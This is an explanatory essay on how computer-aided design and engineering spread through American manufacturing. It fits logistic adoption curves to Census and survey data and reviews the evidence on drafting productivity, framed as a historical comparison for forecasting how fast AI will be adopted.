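# How fast computer-aided engineering spread, and what that implies for AI

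## Computer-aided design and engineering, and how the speed of their spread is measured

Computer-aided design (CAD) is software for drawing parts and products and modelling them in two or three dimensions. Computer-aided engineering (CAE) is software that calculates how a design will behave, for example whether a bracket will bend under its load or how a car body will crumple in a crash. A National Academies glossary defines them similarly, with CAD replacing paper drafting and CAE covering analysis by mathematical and simulation models. Both kinds of software developed in the 1950s and 1960s inside a few large aerospace and car companies, and later reached small firms. Forecasters can compare their predictions of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will enter industries where a design error can kill people with the long history of CAD and CAE entering those same industries.

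### Design work before computers

Engineering offices of the 1950s made most decisions through drawings. A draughtsman turned the engineer's idea into a dimensioned drawing exact enough for a workshop to build from. He drew first in pencil, with a T-square, triangles and compasses, then fixed tracing cloth over the sheet and copied every line in ink, according to David Weisberg's history of the CAD industry (hosted by the software company Shapr3D). Aircraft makers had to draw large components at full size because they could not make accurate templates from smaller drawings. General Motors Research Laboratories' *The GM DAC-I System* (1964) describes how the engineer settled questions such as where part B could go if part A grew while the draughtsman was still drawing, though some stayed open until someone had built a prototype. The engineer and the draughtsman were often the same man.

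Stress engineers calculated whether the part on a drawing would hold, using slide rules, desk calculators and printed tables, some of which contained errors. Weisberg remembers spending most of a weekend on the frame of a small two-storey building, a student exercise in the late 1950s. Some engineers instead used electric analog computers, circuits whose voltages and currents followed the same equations as the structure. Digital machines had replaced these by the end of the 1960s, according to Caltech's account of the period. Hand methods worked best for simple shapes, so firms also loaded real parts until they broke.

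Engineers tested airflow in a wind tunnel, a duct in which fans drive air past a scale model while instruments measure lift, drag and other forces. Each change of shape required a new or altered model and another run.

### What the software replaced and what it added

CAD replaced the drawing board fairly directly. The operator draws on a screen and the computer stores the shape as numbers, so a part can be changed without redrawing the sheet. Kaplinski (1982), in *The Impact of Electronics on the International Economic Setting*, a study for the United Nations, saw a larger consequence, which was that stored data could replace paper drawings as the link between designers and the factory. The data can go straight to machine tools under computer numerical control (CNC), meaning tools steered by a built-in computer. Renault was already driving milling machines from digital models of car surfaces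 by 1972.

Finite element analysis is a way of calculating stress or deformation by dividing a structure into many small connected pieces, or elements. Each element is simple enough for a formula to relate the forces on it to the movement of its corners. The program gathers all the formulas into one system of equations:

K u = f

Here f lists the loads, u lists the unknown movements, and K holds the stiffness of the whole assembly. The program solves for u, then uses the movements to work out how far each element has stretched and how much stress it carries. Smaller elements generally bring the answer closer to the behaviour of the real structure, but they add equations. Solving so many equations with a slide rule is impractical. NASTRAN, the structural analysis program that NASA commissioned in the 1960s, could handle more than 65,000 unknowns.

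Much of that calculation was new work. *NASA Computer Program Aids American Designers* (Zylstra, 1972) reported that engineers who used NASTRAN thought they would not have attempted two-thirds of their projects with it otherwise. This is a rough estimate by satisfied users, published in a NASA press release, but it is a reason not to assume that each hour of simulation replaced an hour of other work.

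Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) applies a related idea to air or liquid. A CFD program divides the space around a wing into small cells and solves approximations to the equations of fluid motion to find the pressures on the wing's surface, and from them the lift and drag. Engineers can use CFD to replace some wind tunnel runs and to try shapes that nobody would have paid to build as physical models. How far they can trust the results depends on validation, which means checking them against physical measurements.

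### A short chronology

Calculation moved onto computers before drawing did. General Motors' research laboratory had a card-programmed calculator in 1952, yet its staff wrote in 1964 that graphical methods had hardly changed in fifteen years. Two projects of the early 1960s moved drawing onto computers. *Sketchpad* (Sutherland, 2003), a reissue of the doctoral thesis that Sutherland submitted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 1963, describes a system in which the user drew directly on a computer display. General Motors had started its own programme in 1959, and Kaplinski counts it as the first industrial application of CAD. Its system, DAC-1, was running by early 1963. When a designer touched part of a picture on the screen with an electronic pencil, the program responded to that part. The laboratory expected each hour at the console to use six minutes of mainframe time,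 so it arranged for the mainframe to run other jobs in between. According to the Computer History Museum's *Computerizing Car Design*, a new president shelved the system in the late 1960s and broke up its team.

NASTRAN originated in January 1964, when NASA officials noticed at a research review that many of the agency's centres were writing their own structural programs. Computer Sciences Corporation's *Final Report for NASTRAN Project* (1970) records that a committee then found that no existing program was broad enough, aerospace firms kept their methods secret, and no two companies' programs were compatible. NASA awarded the development contract in June 1966 and received the first complete version in April 1969. It released the program to the public in November 1970, for an average price of about $1,700, and by February 1972 more than 70 organisations were using it. NASA now says that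 NASTRAN "opened the door to computer-aided engineering".

Commercial CAD began in 1969, when Applicon and Computervision were founded. They and their rivals sold turnkey systems, which combined computer, screens and software in one working package. A single station cost about $150,000 in 1972, and each further station perhaps $50,000. In 1981 Dassault Systèmes, a spin-off from the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, released CATIA, a three-dimensional design program, and signed an agreement for IBM to sell it worldwide, according to Dassault Systèmes' *History*. Its engineers had been writing software to design wind tunnel models and shorten the testing cycle (McLellan, 2013, *A Brief History of Dassault Systèmes*), so the software was first used to support physical testing.

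The personal computer lowered the price of computer-aided design. IBM's first model went on sale in August 1981 for $1,995, and in 1983 Autodesk sold nearly 1,000 copies of AutoCAD, a drawing program for such machines. The older vendors had taken 17 years to sell their first 100,000 seats (a seat is one user's workplace). The personal-computer vendors sold as many in five years, by 1987, although their programs did much less.

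Late in 1987 Parametric Technology Corporation introduced Pro/ENGINEER, a parametric modelling program. The designer builds a solid model from features such as holes and ribs, and the program recalculates the shape when a dimension is changed. Competitors spent the next five or six years adding similar functions. In the mid-1990s SolidWorks and others brought out three-dimensional modelling software for ordinary Windows computers at $3,000 to $6,000 a seat, about a quarter of the price of full-scale packages. Dassault Systèmes bought SolidWorks in 1997.

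### Four clocks

People can disagree about whether this chronology shows CAD spreading quickly, because they are timing different things. It helps to distinguish first use in an industry, the adoption rate, depth of use, and the acceptance of a calculation in place of a physical test.

First use is the date when the first firm in an industry starts using a technology. For CAD in the car industry, that is about 1963. This date is a poor guide to later adoption, since that firm shelved its system within the decade.

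The adoption rate is the share of plants or firms that use a technology at all. Sales figures can't replace it, because 100,000 seats might be in a few thousand large plants or spread over many small ones. The usual American source is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Technology Survey*, which the Bureau ran in 1988 and 1993. It covered metalworking, machinery, electronics, transport equipment and instrument plants with at least 20 employees. Dunne (1991), in *Technology Usage in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, points out that the 1988 data do not distinguish plants experimenting with a technology from plants using it fully.

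Depth of use is the share of an adopter's relevant work done with the technology. McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms (1996), in *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth*, note that a plant may report using a technology that it uses for only a very small part of its output. The 1993 survey partly fixed this by counting workstations and pieces of equipment.

A firm could adopt early CAD without its design engineers using it themselves. Terminals were so expensive that many firms kept them in a separate department, where engineers handed in sketches and collected the plots hours or days later. Firms began training design engineers to do the work themselves only when prices fell. This training is an example of complementary change, which includes the new training, work organisation and data systems that a firm needs to benefit from a technology. Firms often pay for these changes early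 and see the gains late, so measured productivity falls after adoption and rises later, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve.

The last measure is when someone with authority, such as the firm's chief engineer or a regulator, accepts a calculation where they used to demand a test. In aviation, certification by analysis means showing a regulator by calculation that a product meets a rule, with less physical testing or none. A firm can simulate every load on a part and still have to break one in a test rig, so extensive use of simulation does not by itself mean that testing has declined.

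### The logistic curve

Economists have measured the speed at which innovations spread since at least the 1950s; Dunne cites Griliches's 1957 study of agriculture and Mansfield's 1968 work on manufacturing. The curve they commonly fit to adoption rates is the logistic, which is S-shaped:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here p is the share of plants using the technology in year t, t0 is the year in which half of them use it, and k sets the curve's steepness. The curve is S-shaped because it grows at a rate of k·p·(1 − p). One reading is that non-users learn from users, so growth is slow at first when there are few users to copy, fastest when half of the plants use the technology, and slow again when few non-users remain.

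To get k out of survey figures, divide the share of users by the share of non-users. With the formula above this gives

p / (1 − p) = exp(k(t − t0))

and, taking logarithms of both sides,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t0)

The right-hand side is a straight line in t with slope k, so k is the change in ln(p/(1−p)) per year. Two surveys are enough to estimate k. The estimate is the difference between the two logarithms divided by the number of years between the surveys.

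The 10-to-90 time is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. Over that period the logarithm rises by 4.39, from ln(1/9), or −2.197, to ln(9), or +2.197. Since it rises by k per year, the 10-to-90 time is 4.39/k years. If k is 0.2, that is about 22 years.

All of this assumes that every plant will eventually adopt. If adoption levels off at a lower share c, then ln(p/(c − p)) is what rises in a straight line, and the same data give a different k. Suppose 20% of plants use a technology in one survey and 40% in another five years later. Each curve in the table passes exactly through both points.

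| Assumed ceiling | k per year | 10-to-90 time | Predicted adoption after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.196 | 22.4 years | 64% |
| 80% | 0.220 | 20.0 years | 60% |
| 60% | 0.277 | 15.8 years | 53% |
| 50% | 0.358 | 12.3 years | 48% |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 50% nearly halves the 10-to-90 time, but the shorter time is for a climb from 5% to 45% of all plants. Two surveys are not enough to tell which row is right, but a third some years later can help.

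Weisberg, writing in the late 2000s, says that engineers in developed countries design virtually nothing without CAD. IndustryWeek's *2007 IW/MPI Census* (2007) found it in just over half of American plants, and a 2023 survey of 268 manufacturers in *Technology Use and US Manufacturing Productivity* (2024) still put its use only somewhere above 50%. All three can be true if many plants make parts to other people's designs and have little to draw. In that case the highest share of plants that would ever adopt CAD is well under 100%, and a 10-to-90 time that assumes a 100% ceiling is too long.

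The curve also only ever rises, although plants drop technologies as well as adopt them. McGuckin and colleagues followed 1,708 plants through both Census surveys and found that the average plant added or dropped about four of the 17 listed technologies, while its total rose by less than one. Some of these changes are reporting errors. They also found that some people misremembered when their plant had first used a technology, so adoption dates collected years afterwards are a weak basis for a curve.

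### One box for drawing and simulation

The main American surveys did not count simulation separately. The Census Bureau's list has a single entry for computer-aided design or engineering, and IndustryWeek also asked about the two together. A workshop with one drawing program on a personal computer would have given the same answer as a car maker running crash simulations on a mainframe. These surveys therefore can't provide a clean adoption curve for simulation alone.

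The share of plants using simulation cannot have been higher than the combined figure for the same year, because every plant that ran simulations belongs in the combined count. It was probably much lower, given how cheap and simple drawing software became. The combined growth rate sets no limit on how fast simulation spread, because simulation could have spread faster or slower than drawing.

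## American metalworking plants, 1974 to 2007

American metalworking plants offer the best measure of how fast CAD spread, because economists and the Census Bureau both counted its users there while the number was still rising. Both found CAD in a little over half of plants by 1993, but their figures imply different speeds. Fitted to a logistic curve, one set gives a 10-to-90 time of about 13 years and the other about 27.

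### Two surveys, two speeds

Åstebro, Colombo and Seri (2005), in *The Diffusion of Complementary ICTs*, analysed a 1993 survey of 26 metalworking industries picked at random. Of the 1,569 plants sampled, 330 gave usable answers, a response rate of 21%. Respondents gave the year their plant first used CAD. The earliest was 1974, and the share of plants with CAD rose from 4% in 1983 to 54% in 1993.

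The Census Bureau wrote to 10,526 plants in 1988, of which 9,682 replied, and to another 8,336 in 1993. It weighted the answers to represent all of the roughly 40,000 plants within the survey's scope. McGuckin and colleagues report that 39.0% of plants used CAD in 1988 and 58.8% in 1993, a rise from about 15,400 plants to about 25,300.

For the 330 plants, the slope of the logistic curve from 1983 to 1993 is:

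k = (ln(0.54/0.46) − ln(0.04/0.96)) / 10 = (0.160 + 3.178) / 10 = 0.334

For the Census plants, from 1988 to 1993:

k = (ln(0.588/0.412) − ln(0.390/0.610)) / 5 = (0.356 + 0.447) / 5 = 0.161

Dividing 4.39 by each slope gives 13 and 27 years for adoption to rise from 10% to 90%. No group of plants took the average of 20 years, and the reasons for the gap are more useful than the average.

### Why the speeds differ

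Some of the gap could be chance. Four per cent of 330 is about 13 plants, and another sample could easily have given 2% or 6%. The 10-to-90 time would fall to 11 years with 2% and rise to 15 with 6%, so sampling error of that size cannot explain a time of 27 years.

The 1983 figure also relies on respondents' memory, which McGuckin and colleagues found unreliable for adoption dates. If the 330 respondents tended to remember adopting CAD later than they did, the 1983 figure is too low and the curve is too steep. Plants that closed before 1993 are missing from the data.

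The main reason, though, is probably that adoption slowed. Extended backwards, the Census line implies that 15% of plants had CAD in 1980 and 6% in 1974, the year of the first adoption in the smaller survey. Both figures are implausibly high. Kaplinski quotes an estimate by Henwood that fewer than 5% of American mechanical engineering firms used CAD in 1980. To get from 5% in 1980 to the Census Bureau's 39% in 1988, k must have been at least 0.31, which is a 10-to-90 time of 14 years or less. After 1988 it was 0.16. If k had stayed at 0.31, adoption would have risen by nearly 8 percentage points a year around the halfway mark, but it rose by only 4.

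The smaller survey is consistent with the same slowdown. Of the plants in that sample that adopted CAD, 34.6% did so between 1989 and 1991, so at most 35% of all plants had it by the end of 1988. If the share was near 35%, k was about 0.5 before 1988 and 0.15 after, close to the Census rate. If many plants adopted in 1992 and 1993, the slowdown was milder.

A ceiling below 100% would produce this pattern. Dunne reran his analysis of the 1988 survey without the plants that had called a technology inappropriate to their production process. This removed 20% to 40% of plants, depending on which of six technologies he was analyzing. The share removed was probably nearer 20% for CAD, the most widely used of the six, which suggests a ceiling of around 80% based on plants' views in 1988. The table shows how different ceilings change the two estimates.

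| Assumed ceiling | 10-to-90 time from the 330 plants | 10-to-90 time from the Census plants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.2 years | 27.4 years |
| 80% | 12.0 years | 20.5 years |
| 70% | 10.9 years | 15.4 years |

The estimates move closer together as the ceiling falls, but still differ. The time CAD took to reach just over half of the 330 plants does not depend on the curve. It was 19 years from the first adoption among those plants and 30 years from General Motors' first working system.

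### Which industries used it

Use of CAD grew more between 1988 and 1993 than use of any of the other 16 technologies on the Census Bureau's list. The share of plants with numerically controlled machine tools rose from 41.4% to 46.9%, and several technologies, including the more complex kinds of robot, lost users. CAD's 27-year pace was therefore quick for factory equipment at the time.

Kaplinski predicted in 1982 that CAD would spread furthest in industries where draughtsmen made up a large share of the workforce, and he listed those shares from American figures for 1960. The table shows them beside what the Census Bureau later found. The values of k assume a ceiling of 100%.

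| Industry group | Draughtsmen per 100 workers, 1960 | CAD use, 1988 | CAD use, 1993 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronic equipment | 2.08 | 48.5% | 64.2% | 0.13 |
| Instruments | 1.94 | 48.9% | 65.5% | 0.14 |
| Industrial machinery | 1.92 | 43.2% | 64.1% | 0.17 |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.53 | 26.8% | 46.5% | 0.17 |
| Transport equipment | 1.18 | 39.9% | 53.9% | 0.11 |

As predicted, the three industries with the most draughtsmen were the three heaviest users in both years. Transport equipment was the surprise, because it includes the car and aircraft makers that pioneered CAD, such as General Motors and Lockheed. By 1993 CAD use in its plants was below the average for all five groups, and its rate of adoption was the slowest. This is probably because the group includes many suppliers, which work from their customers' drawings.

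### After 1993

If adoption had kept following the two curves, 93% of metalworking plants would have used CAD by 2007 on the Census slope, and 99% on the steeper one. IndustryWeek's census that year found CAD or CAE in only 52.4% of plants, but it covered all manufacturing, not just metalworking.

The effect of including other industries is clearest among large plants. In the 1988 survey, 86% of metalworking plants with 500 or more employees used CAD or CAE. In 2007, the figure for plants of that size across all manufacturing was 64.3%. Large engineering plants are very unlikely to have given up their design software in between. The 2007 figure is probably lower because it includes plants such as bakeries and clothing factories, which have little to draw. In 1960 the food industry employed 6 draughtsmen per 10,000 workers and the clothing industry 2. The 2007 figure therefore cannot serve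 as a third point on the metalworking curve or show whether that curve had levelled off.

Small plants were still behind in 2007, when 43.1% of those with fewer than 100 employees used CAD or CAE. Among the finalists for the magazine's Best Plants award in 2006, 96% did.

Official figures since then count broader categories. Statistics Canada (2023) found that 74.9% of Canadian manufacturers used at least one advanced technology in 2022. *Rate of advanced technology adoption by technology domain, 2022*, also from Statistics Canada, ranks design and information control first among 15 groups of technologies, on a chart whose scale ends at 40%. That group includes more than CAD, and the chart covers service firms and utilities as well as factories, so it cannot extend the American curve either.

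### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Kaplinski made the clearest numerical forecast. Starting from Henwood's figure of less than 5% of American industry in 1980, he estimated that about 20% of manufacturing would be using CAD by 1985 if growth continued at its current pace. The Census Bureau did not survey plants in 1985, so checking his forecast means estimating that year's use from a curve, and the estimate depends a good deal on which curve is chosen.

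The curve through the 330 plants puts CAD use at about 8% in 1985, which would make Kaplinski's forecast more than double the actual share. Extending the Census line back from 1988 gives 28% and would make the forecast too low. But that line is unreliable before 1988, since it also puts 15% of plants on CAD in 1980. A curve drawn from 5% in 1980 to the Census Bureau's 39% in 1988 passes through 20% in 1985. That would make the forecast almost exactly right for metalworking but too high for manufacturing as a whole, which is what Kaplinski was forecasting.

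Early sales growth was a poor guide to the later size of the market. Revenue at the main American vendors grew by 85% a year between 1978 and 1980, to $575 million, and one observer expected that pace to last through at least 1982. Had it continued until 1987, sales that year would have reached about $42 billion, but the actual market was $4.6 billion.

The consulting firm INPUT interviewed 76 organisations that already had CAD (61 American, nine European and six Japanese) for its report *Improving the Productivity of Engineering and Manufacturing Using CAD/CAM* (1981). Interviewers asked how likely computer files were to make conventional manufacturing drawings obsolete, on a scale from 1 (impossible) through 5 (an even chance) to 10 (certain). The average answer was 2.4 for 1983, 4.6 for 1986 and 6.9 for 1990. INPUT concluded that files would replace most drawings by 1990.

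In 1993, most plants that had CAD still did not use its output to control machines. Census Bureau figures show that the share of all plants doing so rose from 16.9% in 1988 to 25.6% in 1993, but it stayed at 43% or 44% of the plants with CAD. The share using a digital representation of CAD output rose only from 9.9% to 11.3%, and so fell from a quarter of CAD users to less than a fifth. Most of the new adopters were evidently using CAD only for drafting.

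The comparison is a little unfair to INPUT, because its respondents were early and mostly committed users, while the Census Bureau counted everybody. Some of INPUT's respondents also foresaw the obstacle, saying that their own firms could manage without drawings but their suppliers could not accept digital data. One compared CAD to the word processor, which had made it easier to change what went on paper without getting rid of the paper.

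INPUT's respondents were also hopeful about solid modelling, which represents a part as a complete three-dimensional volume. Nine of 74 were using it in 1981, some only experimentally, and another 47 expected to be using it by 1986. INPUT doubted that reliable systems would be ready by then. In 1984, CAD experts told the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, that firms were not using the solid modelling systems already on sale because the systems needed too much computing power.

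*CAD/CAM/CAE Technology Assessment (1988-1998)* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 1988) forecast capabilities, so it has no share of plants to compare with the surveys. Its most specific prediction was that feature-based modelling software such as Pro/ENGINEER, which only two small companies then sold, would be generally available in five to ten years. Competitors had largely caught up with Pro/ENGINEER by about 1993, so the forecast held, at the early end of its range.

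The Department also repeated a software vendor's rule of thumb that users take about five years to understand and apply each new generation of modelling tools. By that rule, many firms would not have made full use of feature-based modelling until around the end of the 1990s.

The same report reviewed the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 projections and judged most of them realistic. The two exceptions were that cheap, powerful workstations for mechanical design had arrived sooner than projected, and that extensive integration of design with manufacturing was running late. The Census figures support the finding on integration, and INPUT's respondents had made the same mistake about drawings. Forecasters were reasonably accurate about what vendors would be able to sell, but much less accurate about how soon factories would reorganise around it.

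### Why large plants came first

In 1988, use of CAD or CAE varied more with plant size than with anything else Dunne examined. The unweighted share of plants using it was 34% among those with 20 to 99 employees, 57% among those with 100 to 499, and 86% among those with 500 or more. Age mattered far less. Among the smallest plants, 41% of those up to five years old used it, compared with 26% of those over 30, but among the largest there was hardly any difference.

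The equipment was more economical for large plants. According to Kaplinski, in the early 1980s a minicomputer-based system was unlikely to pay for itself with fewer than ten designers, and a mainframe-based system needed about 20. With roughly two draughtsmen per 100 workers, a plant with ten draughtsmen would have about 500 workers.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because small plants still lagged after single-user systems appeared. Åstebro (2002), in *Noncapital Investment Costs and the Adoption of CAD and CNC*, tested four reasons why size might matter and found support for only one, that large plants can spread the costs that come on top of the equipment, such as training, over more work. The data did not support the other three, that large plants replace equipment more often, tolerate more risk, or had learned more from earlier technology.

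These other costs were substantial. INPUT's respondents reported that new operators needed three to four weeks of initial training and nearly 20 weeks to become fully proficient. Working out how to use the system and fit it into the office's routines takes about the same effort whether the plant produces 200 drawings a year or 20,000.

Åstebro also found that the size of the parent firm, and whether it owned several plants, made no difference after controlling for plant size. Dunne had found that plants belonging to multi-plant firms were more likely to use CAD even after controlling for size, but he sorted plants into only three size classes, so those belonging to multi-plant firms may just have been the larger ones in each class.

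Research spending may also help explain which plants adopted CAD. For a subset of 2,434 mostly large plants, Dunne matched CAD use in 1988 to the parent company's spending on research and development in 1974, relative to sales. An otherwise average plant had a 70% chance of using CAD or CAE if its parent did no research, 75% if its parent's research spending was average, and 80% if it was one standard deviation above average. The spending came 14 years before the survey, so CAD is unlikely to have caused it. Firms that did more research probably had more people able to judge the new tools and get them working, though they may also just have been better run.

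### Falling prices

IBM's first system with graphics, which aerospace firms used in the 1960s, cost $3 million. By the late 1970s an average system from Computervision, the market leader, cost between $345,000 and $412,000 adjusted for inflation, with no clear trend from year to year. Each system had several terminals. In 1982 Kaplinski put the cost at around $70,000 per terminal for a minicomputer system, and at $30,000 to $50,000 for a simple drawing system with its own microprocessor. A draughtsman's board and instruments cost about $2,000.

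By early 1988, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, a CAD seat cost an average of $90,000 on a mainframe or minicomputer, $30,000 on a workstation and $12,000 on a microcomputer. The most expensive systems did more than they had six years earlier but were no cheaper. The least a plant could spend on CAD had fallen by more than half, and it fell again in the mid-1990s, to a few thousand dollars.

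Price alone does not explain the timing of adoption. Kaplinski calculated when a simple drawing system would pay for itself, allowing $35,000 for the system, $5,000 for a share in a plotter and $10,000 for space and services. If the firm borrowed the full amount at 15% and repaid it over three years, it would pay about $21,900 a year. If one operator with CAD does the work of three draughtsmen, the firm saves two salaries, so the system pays for itself wherever a draughtsman costs more than about $11,000 a year including overheads. In one American aerospace firm he studied, that cost was about $42,000.

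By that calculation, CAD was already well worth its price for almost any American drawing office in 1982, but only 4% of the 330 plants had it in 1983. The calculation leaves out training and assumes enough drawing to keep the operator busy all day. It does not apply to a workshop with one draughtsman, which cannot save two salaries.

INPUT's respondents, who had already bought CAD, rated cost the least important factor in choosing a system, usually by a wide margin, and put the quality and flexibility of the software first. The survey therefore left out plants that found CAD too expensive.

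Åstebro and colleagues found that plants were more likely to adopt CAD as prices fell, but more likely to wait when they could expect prices to fall further. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because there was no price series for CAD itself and the study used the price of computers and peripherals instead. Computer prices fell steadily throughout the period while software improved and more people learned to use it, which makes the effects of these trends hard to separate statistically.

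### Plants that already had computer-controlled machines

CAD was worth more to a plant whose machine tools could use its data. Åstebro and colleagues express this as a sum:

gain from both = gain from CAD alone + gain from CNC alone + v

CNC and CAD are complementary if v is greater than zero. Nobody can observe v directly, so the study looks for its effects on the order in which plants bought the two technologies. The model follows each plant year by year through four states (neither technology, CNC only, CAD only, both) and estimates the probability of moving from one state to another. If v is positive, owning one technology should make a plant more likely to buy the other, and plants should buy the two together more often than they would by chance.

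Plants that adopted one of CAD and CNC were more likely to adopt the other. Of the 330 plants, 189 adopted CAD and 151 adopted CNC. If the two had been unrelated, about 86 plants would have had both, but 120 did. Of the 95 of these plants with known adoption dates, 60 adopted CNC first, 20 adopted CAD first and 15 adopted both in the same year. Plants that had used older numerically controlled machines, which ran from punched tape, were also more likely to go on to adopt CAD.

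Among plants that already had CAD, the larger ones were more likely to add CNC. Size made no difference to whether plants with CNC added CAD, and Åstebro and colleagues suggest that this was because CAD cost less. Plants with CNC were more likely to add CAD if they changed their designs often.

Well-managed plants may buy more of everything, which would produce much of the same pattern even if v were zero. The model partly allows for differences between plants that the survey did not record, but the test is not decisive. If the technologies were complementary, a plant with more design changes should also have been more likely to buy CNC, and there was no sign of this. Only 15 plants adopted both in the same year, too few to say much about why they did. There is stronger evidence that most plants that ended up with both technologies bought CNC machine tools before CAD.

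## Drawing offices and factories: what computer-aided design did to productivity

Firms that bought CAD early said one operator could do the work of about three draughtsmen. Whole design departments gained much less, because designers spent only part of their time on CAD and firms had to pay for training, support staff and waiting time. The gain is even harder to find in factories. Plants with more computer-based technology were more productive, but those that added technology between 1988 and 1993 grew no faster than those that cut back.

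### How much faster drafting became

Kaplinski visited British and American firms for his 1982 study, and 14 of them each gave him an average productivity ratio. This is the hours a job took by hand divided by the hours it took with CAD. The averages ranged from 2:1 at a maker of integrated circuits to 6.6:1 at a maker of electric motors, and 3:1 was typical. In a 1978 survey of 27 American and European users, ratios ranged from 2:1 to 27:1.

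The firms reported these productivity ratios themselves, after spending a great deal on the equipment. Five of the 14 gave exactly 3:1, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. An American aircraft company was more careful, comparing CAD with manual drafting on work that would have taken 43 person-years by hand. It put its ratio at 3.32:1 in 1980, up from 2.5:1 the year before.

Productivity gains varied widely around the average, depending on the drawing. Most users told Kaplinski that CAD was seldom faster for a new design. Changes to an existing design were often more than 20 times faster, and one firm calculated a ratio of 100:1. When another user, a maker of biscuit machines, changed a machine's size by hand, rescaling every component took many hours of routine calculation. The CAD system did it almost at once. An engineer laying out a process plant could also call up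 a stored drawing of a hopper or conveyor belt instead of drawing it again.

The overall ratio therefore depends on what an office draws. Suppose new drawings take as long as before and changes go m times faster. If s is the share of the old working hours that went on new drawings, the overall ratio is:

R = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

| Share of old hours spent on new drawings | Overall ratio if changes are 20 times faster | Overall ratio if changes are 100 times faster |
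|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Differences in the mix of work alone could explain the whole range from 2:1 to 6.6:1, if new drawings took up about 47% of the old hours at the low end and 11% at the high end. The last column shows that even faster editing would have added little. An office that spent 30% of its time on new drawings could never do better than 3.3:1, however quick the changes became. Kaplinski also found lower ratios where firms used CAD mainly for design than where they used it mainly for drafting, which fits this explanation.

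### Savings outside the drawing office

Kaplinski estimated that design accounted for about 15% of a product's total cost on average. A productivity ratio of 3:1 cuts design labour by two-thirds, so a firm that achieved it on all its design work would save at most 10% of total cost, before paying for the equipment.

Some users saved more than that by improving the product. One halved its use of silver, which had made up 30% of its direct production costs, and so cut those costs by 15%. A sheet-metal firm used software to fit the shapes it was cutting closer together, and reduced waste from 40% to 26%. Four users said the main benefit of more accurate drawings was that they spent less on prototypes. Another cut the cost of unforeseen problems on building sites from 15% to 5%.

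CAD could also shorten the time to launch a product. A British firm close to bankruptcy had a year to bring out a redesigned version of its main product and could not find enough draughtsmen. It bought a system with two terminals, and three designers produced 8,000 drawings in the first year. Kaplinski says the job would have taken 12 person-years by hand, a productivity ratio of 4:1. He also says that a draughtsman in the manual office averaged 400 drawings a year, which would make the ratio 6.7:1. Neither figure is a good guide to an ordinary drawing office, because the three designers were trying to save their firm.

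Firms used the time they saved in different ways. One cut 25% of its draughtsmen, then a further 15% of its design and drafting staff once it had stored its designs in the computer. Another expected to displace about two-thirds of its draughtsmen before 1985, as a productivity ratio of 3:1 implies if the workload stays the same. Some firms preferred to produce more drawings with the same staff. Several cut back on contract draughtsmen, who cost about twice as much as permanent staff.

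Savings in drafting were similar from firm to firm, but savings elsewhere in the business varied because they depended on changing how other departments worked. Managers usually took longer to understand and make those changes than operators took to learn the system.

### One aerospace company's design department

*Productivity Linkages in Computer-Aided Design* (Harris, 1994) draws on Harris and a colleague's 1987 study of a large aerospace company. The company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on CAD, and its engineers had used it for several years. The researchers identified the 250 most frequent users from the system's logs, then interviewed and surveyed them.

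The department had about 1,500 designers and 300 workstations. Nearly all the designers had basic training in CAD, but about half rarely or never used it. The rest shared the machines very unequally.

| Designers | Hours a week each spent on CAD |
|---|---|
| 250 most frequent users | 27.8 (their own estimate) |
| 500 occasional users | 10.1 at most |
| 750 others | Few or none |

Harris calculated the figure of 10.1 hours by subtracting the heavy users' time from the time available and dividing the rest among the 500. His arithmetic implies that each workstation was available for 40 hours a week, or 12,000 hours in total. The 1,500 designers worked about 60,000 hours between them, so they could have spent no more than a fifth of their time on CAD. If designers produced three times as much per hour with CAD as at a drawing board, the department would have produced at most 1.4 times as much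 as it could have without CAD.

The heavy users also reported spending an average of 3.5 hours a week waiting for a machine. For 250 people that adds up to 875 hours a week, the working time of about 22 designers. They could do little useful work while they waited, because many design tasks have to be done in sequence. The figure excludes the occasional users, who may have waited longer or stopped trying.

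Running the workstations for longer hours would have eased the shortage. Computervision claimed around 1981 that its American customers ran their systems for an average of 88 hours a week, a schedule that would have more than doubled the aerospace company's workstation hours. Kaplinski points out that a firm whose draughtsmen worked at cheap drawing boards had little reason to introduce a second shift, but one that had spent over $100,000 on each operator's equipment did have a reason.

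### Learning times

The aerospace designers estimated that they had needed an average of 9.4 months of training and practice to become adequately proficient. Harris compares this with a 1986 study of 25 industrial sites in Canada, where the average was 4.7 months. INPUT's respondents gave a similar figure in 1981, nearly 20 weeks. Harris thinks the aerospace figure is higher because the design work was different. Designers there estimated that it took about six months to become proficient at checking models and drawings, and almost twice that for three-dimensional modelling.

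Kaplinski gives two slightly inconsistent accounts of the early months. In one, most operators matched the speed of manual drafting after about three months, consolidated their skills until the sixth, and were near peak efficiency by the end of the first year. In the other, they matched manual drafting after one month, improved slowly until the fifth, when the firm changed its procedures, and reached 3:1 relative to manual drafting by the tenth. If output rose evenly between those points, an operator in the second account would average about 1.8:1 over the first year. A firm that never changed its procedures would presumably do worse.

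Users had to keep learning after that. A few months before Harris's survey, the aerospace company had installed a major update of its CAD software, and designers had to unlearn parts of the old version while coping with faults in the new one. The workstations also differed in features and controls, since they included old and new models from one vendor and trial machines from others.

### From the designer to the organisation

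Harris asked when a more productive designer makes a team more productive, and when a more productive team makes an organisation more productive. He defined productivity at each level as design output divided by the labour that went into it. An organisation's labour includes supervisors and support staff as well as designers, so a gain in designers' productivity may not raise the organisation's productivity, even if no designer works more slowly.

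He thought the most likely losses between the designer and the team were in communication and coordination. Designers complained that CAD cut them off from supervisors and senior colleagues, who used to give them informal advice at the drawing board. Research from before CAD found that engineers got about half of their information from personal contacts. The managers in Kaplinski's study saw the same change as a benefit. They complained that draughtsmen spent only about 30% of their time drawing and much of the rest in discussion, and they reported that CAD had greatly increased the time people spent working. If some of that discussion was about the design, cutting it may have led to mistakes or delays later.

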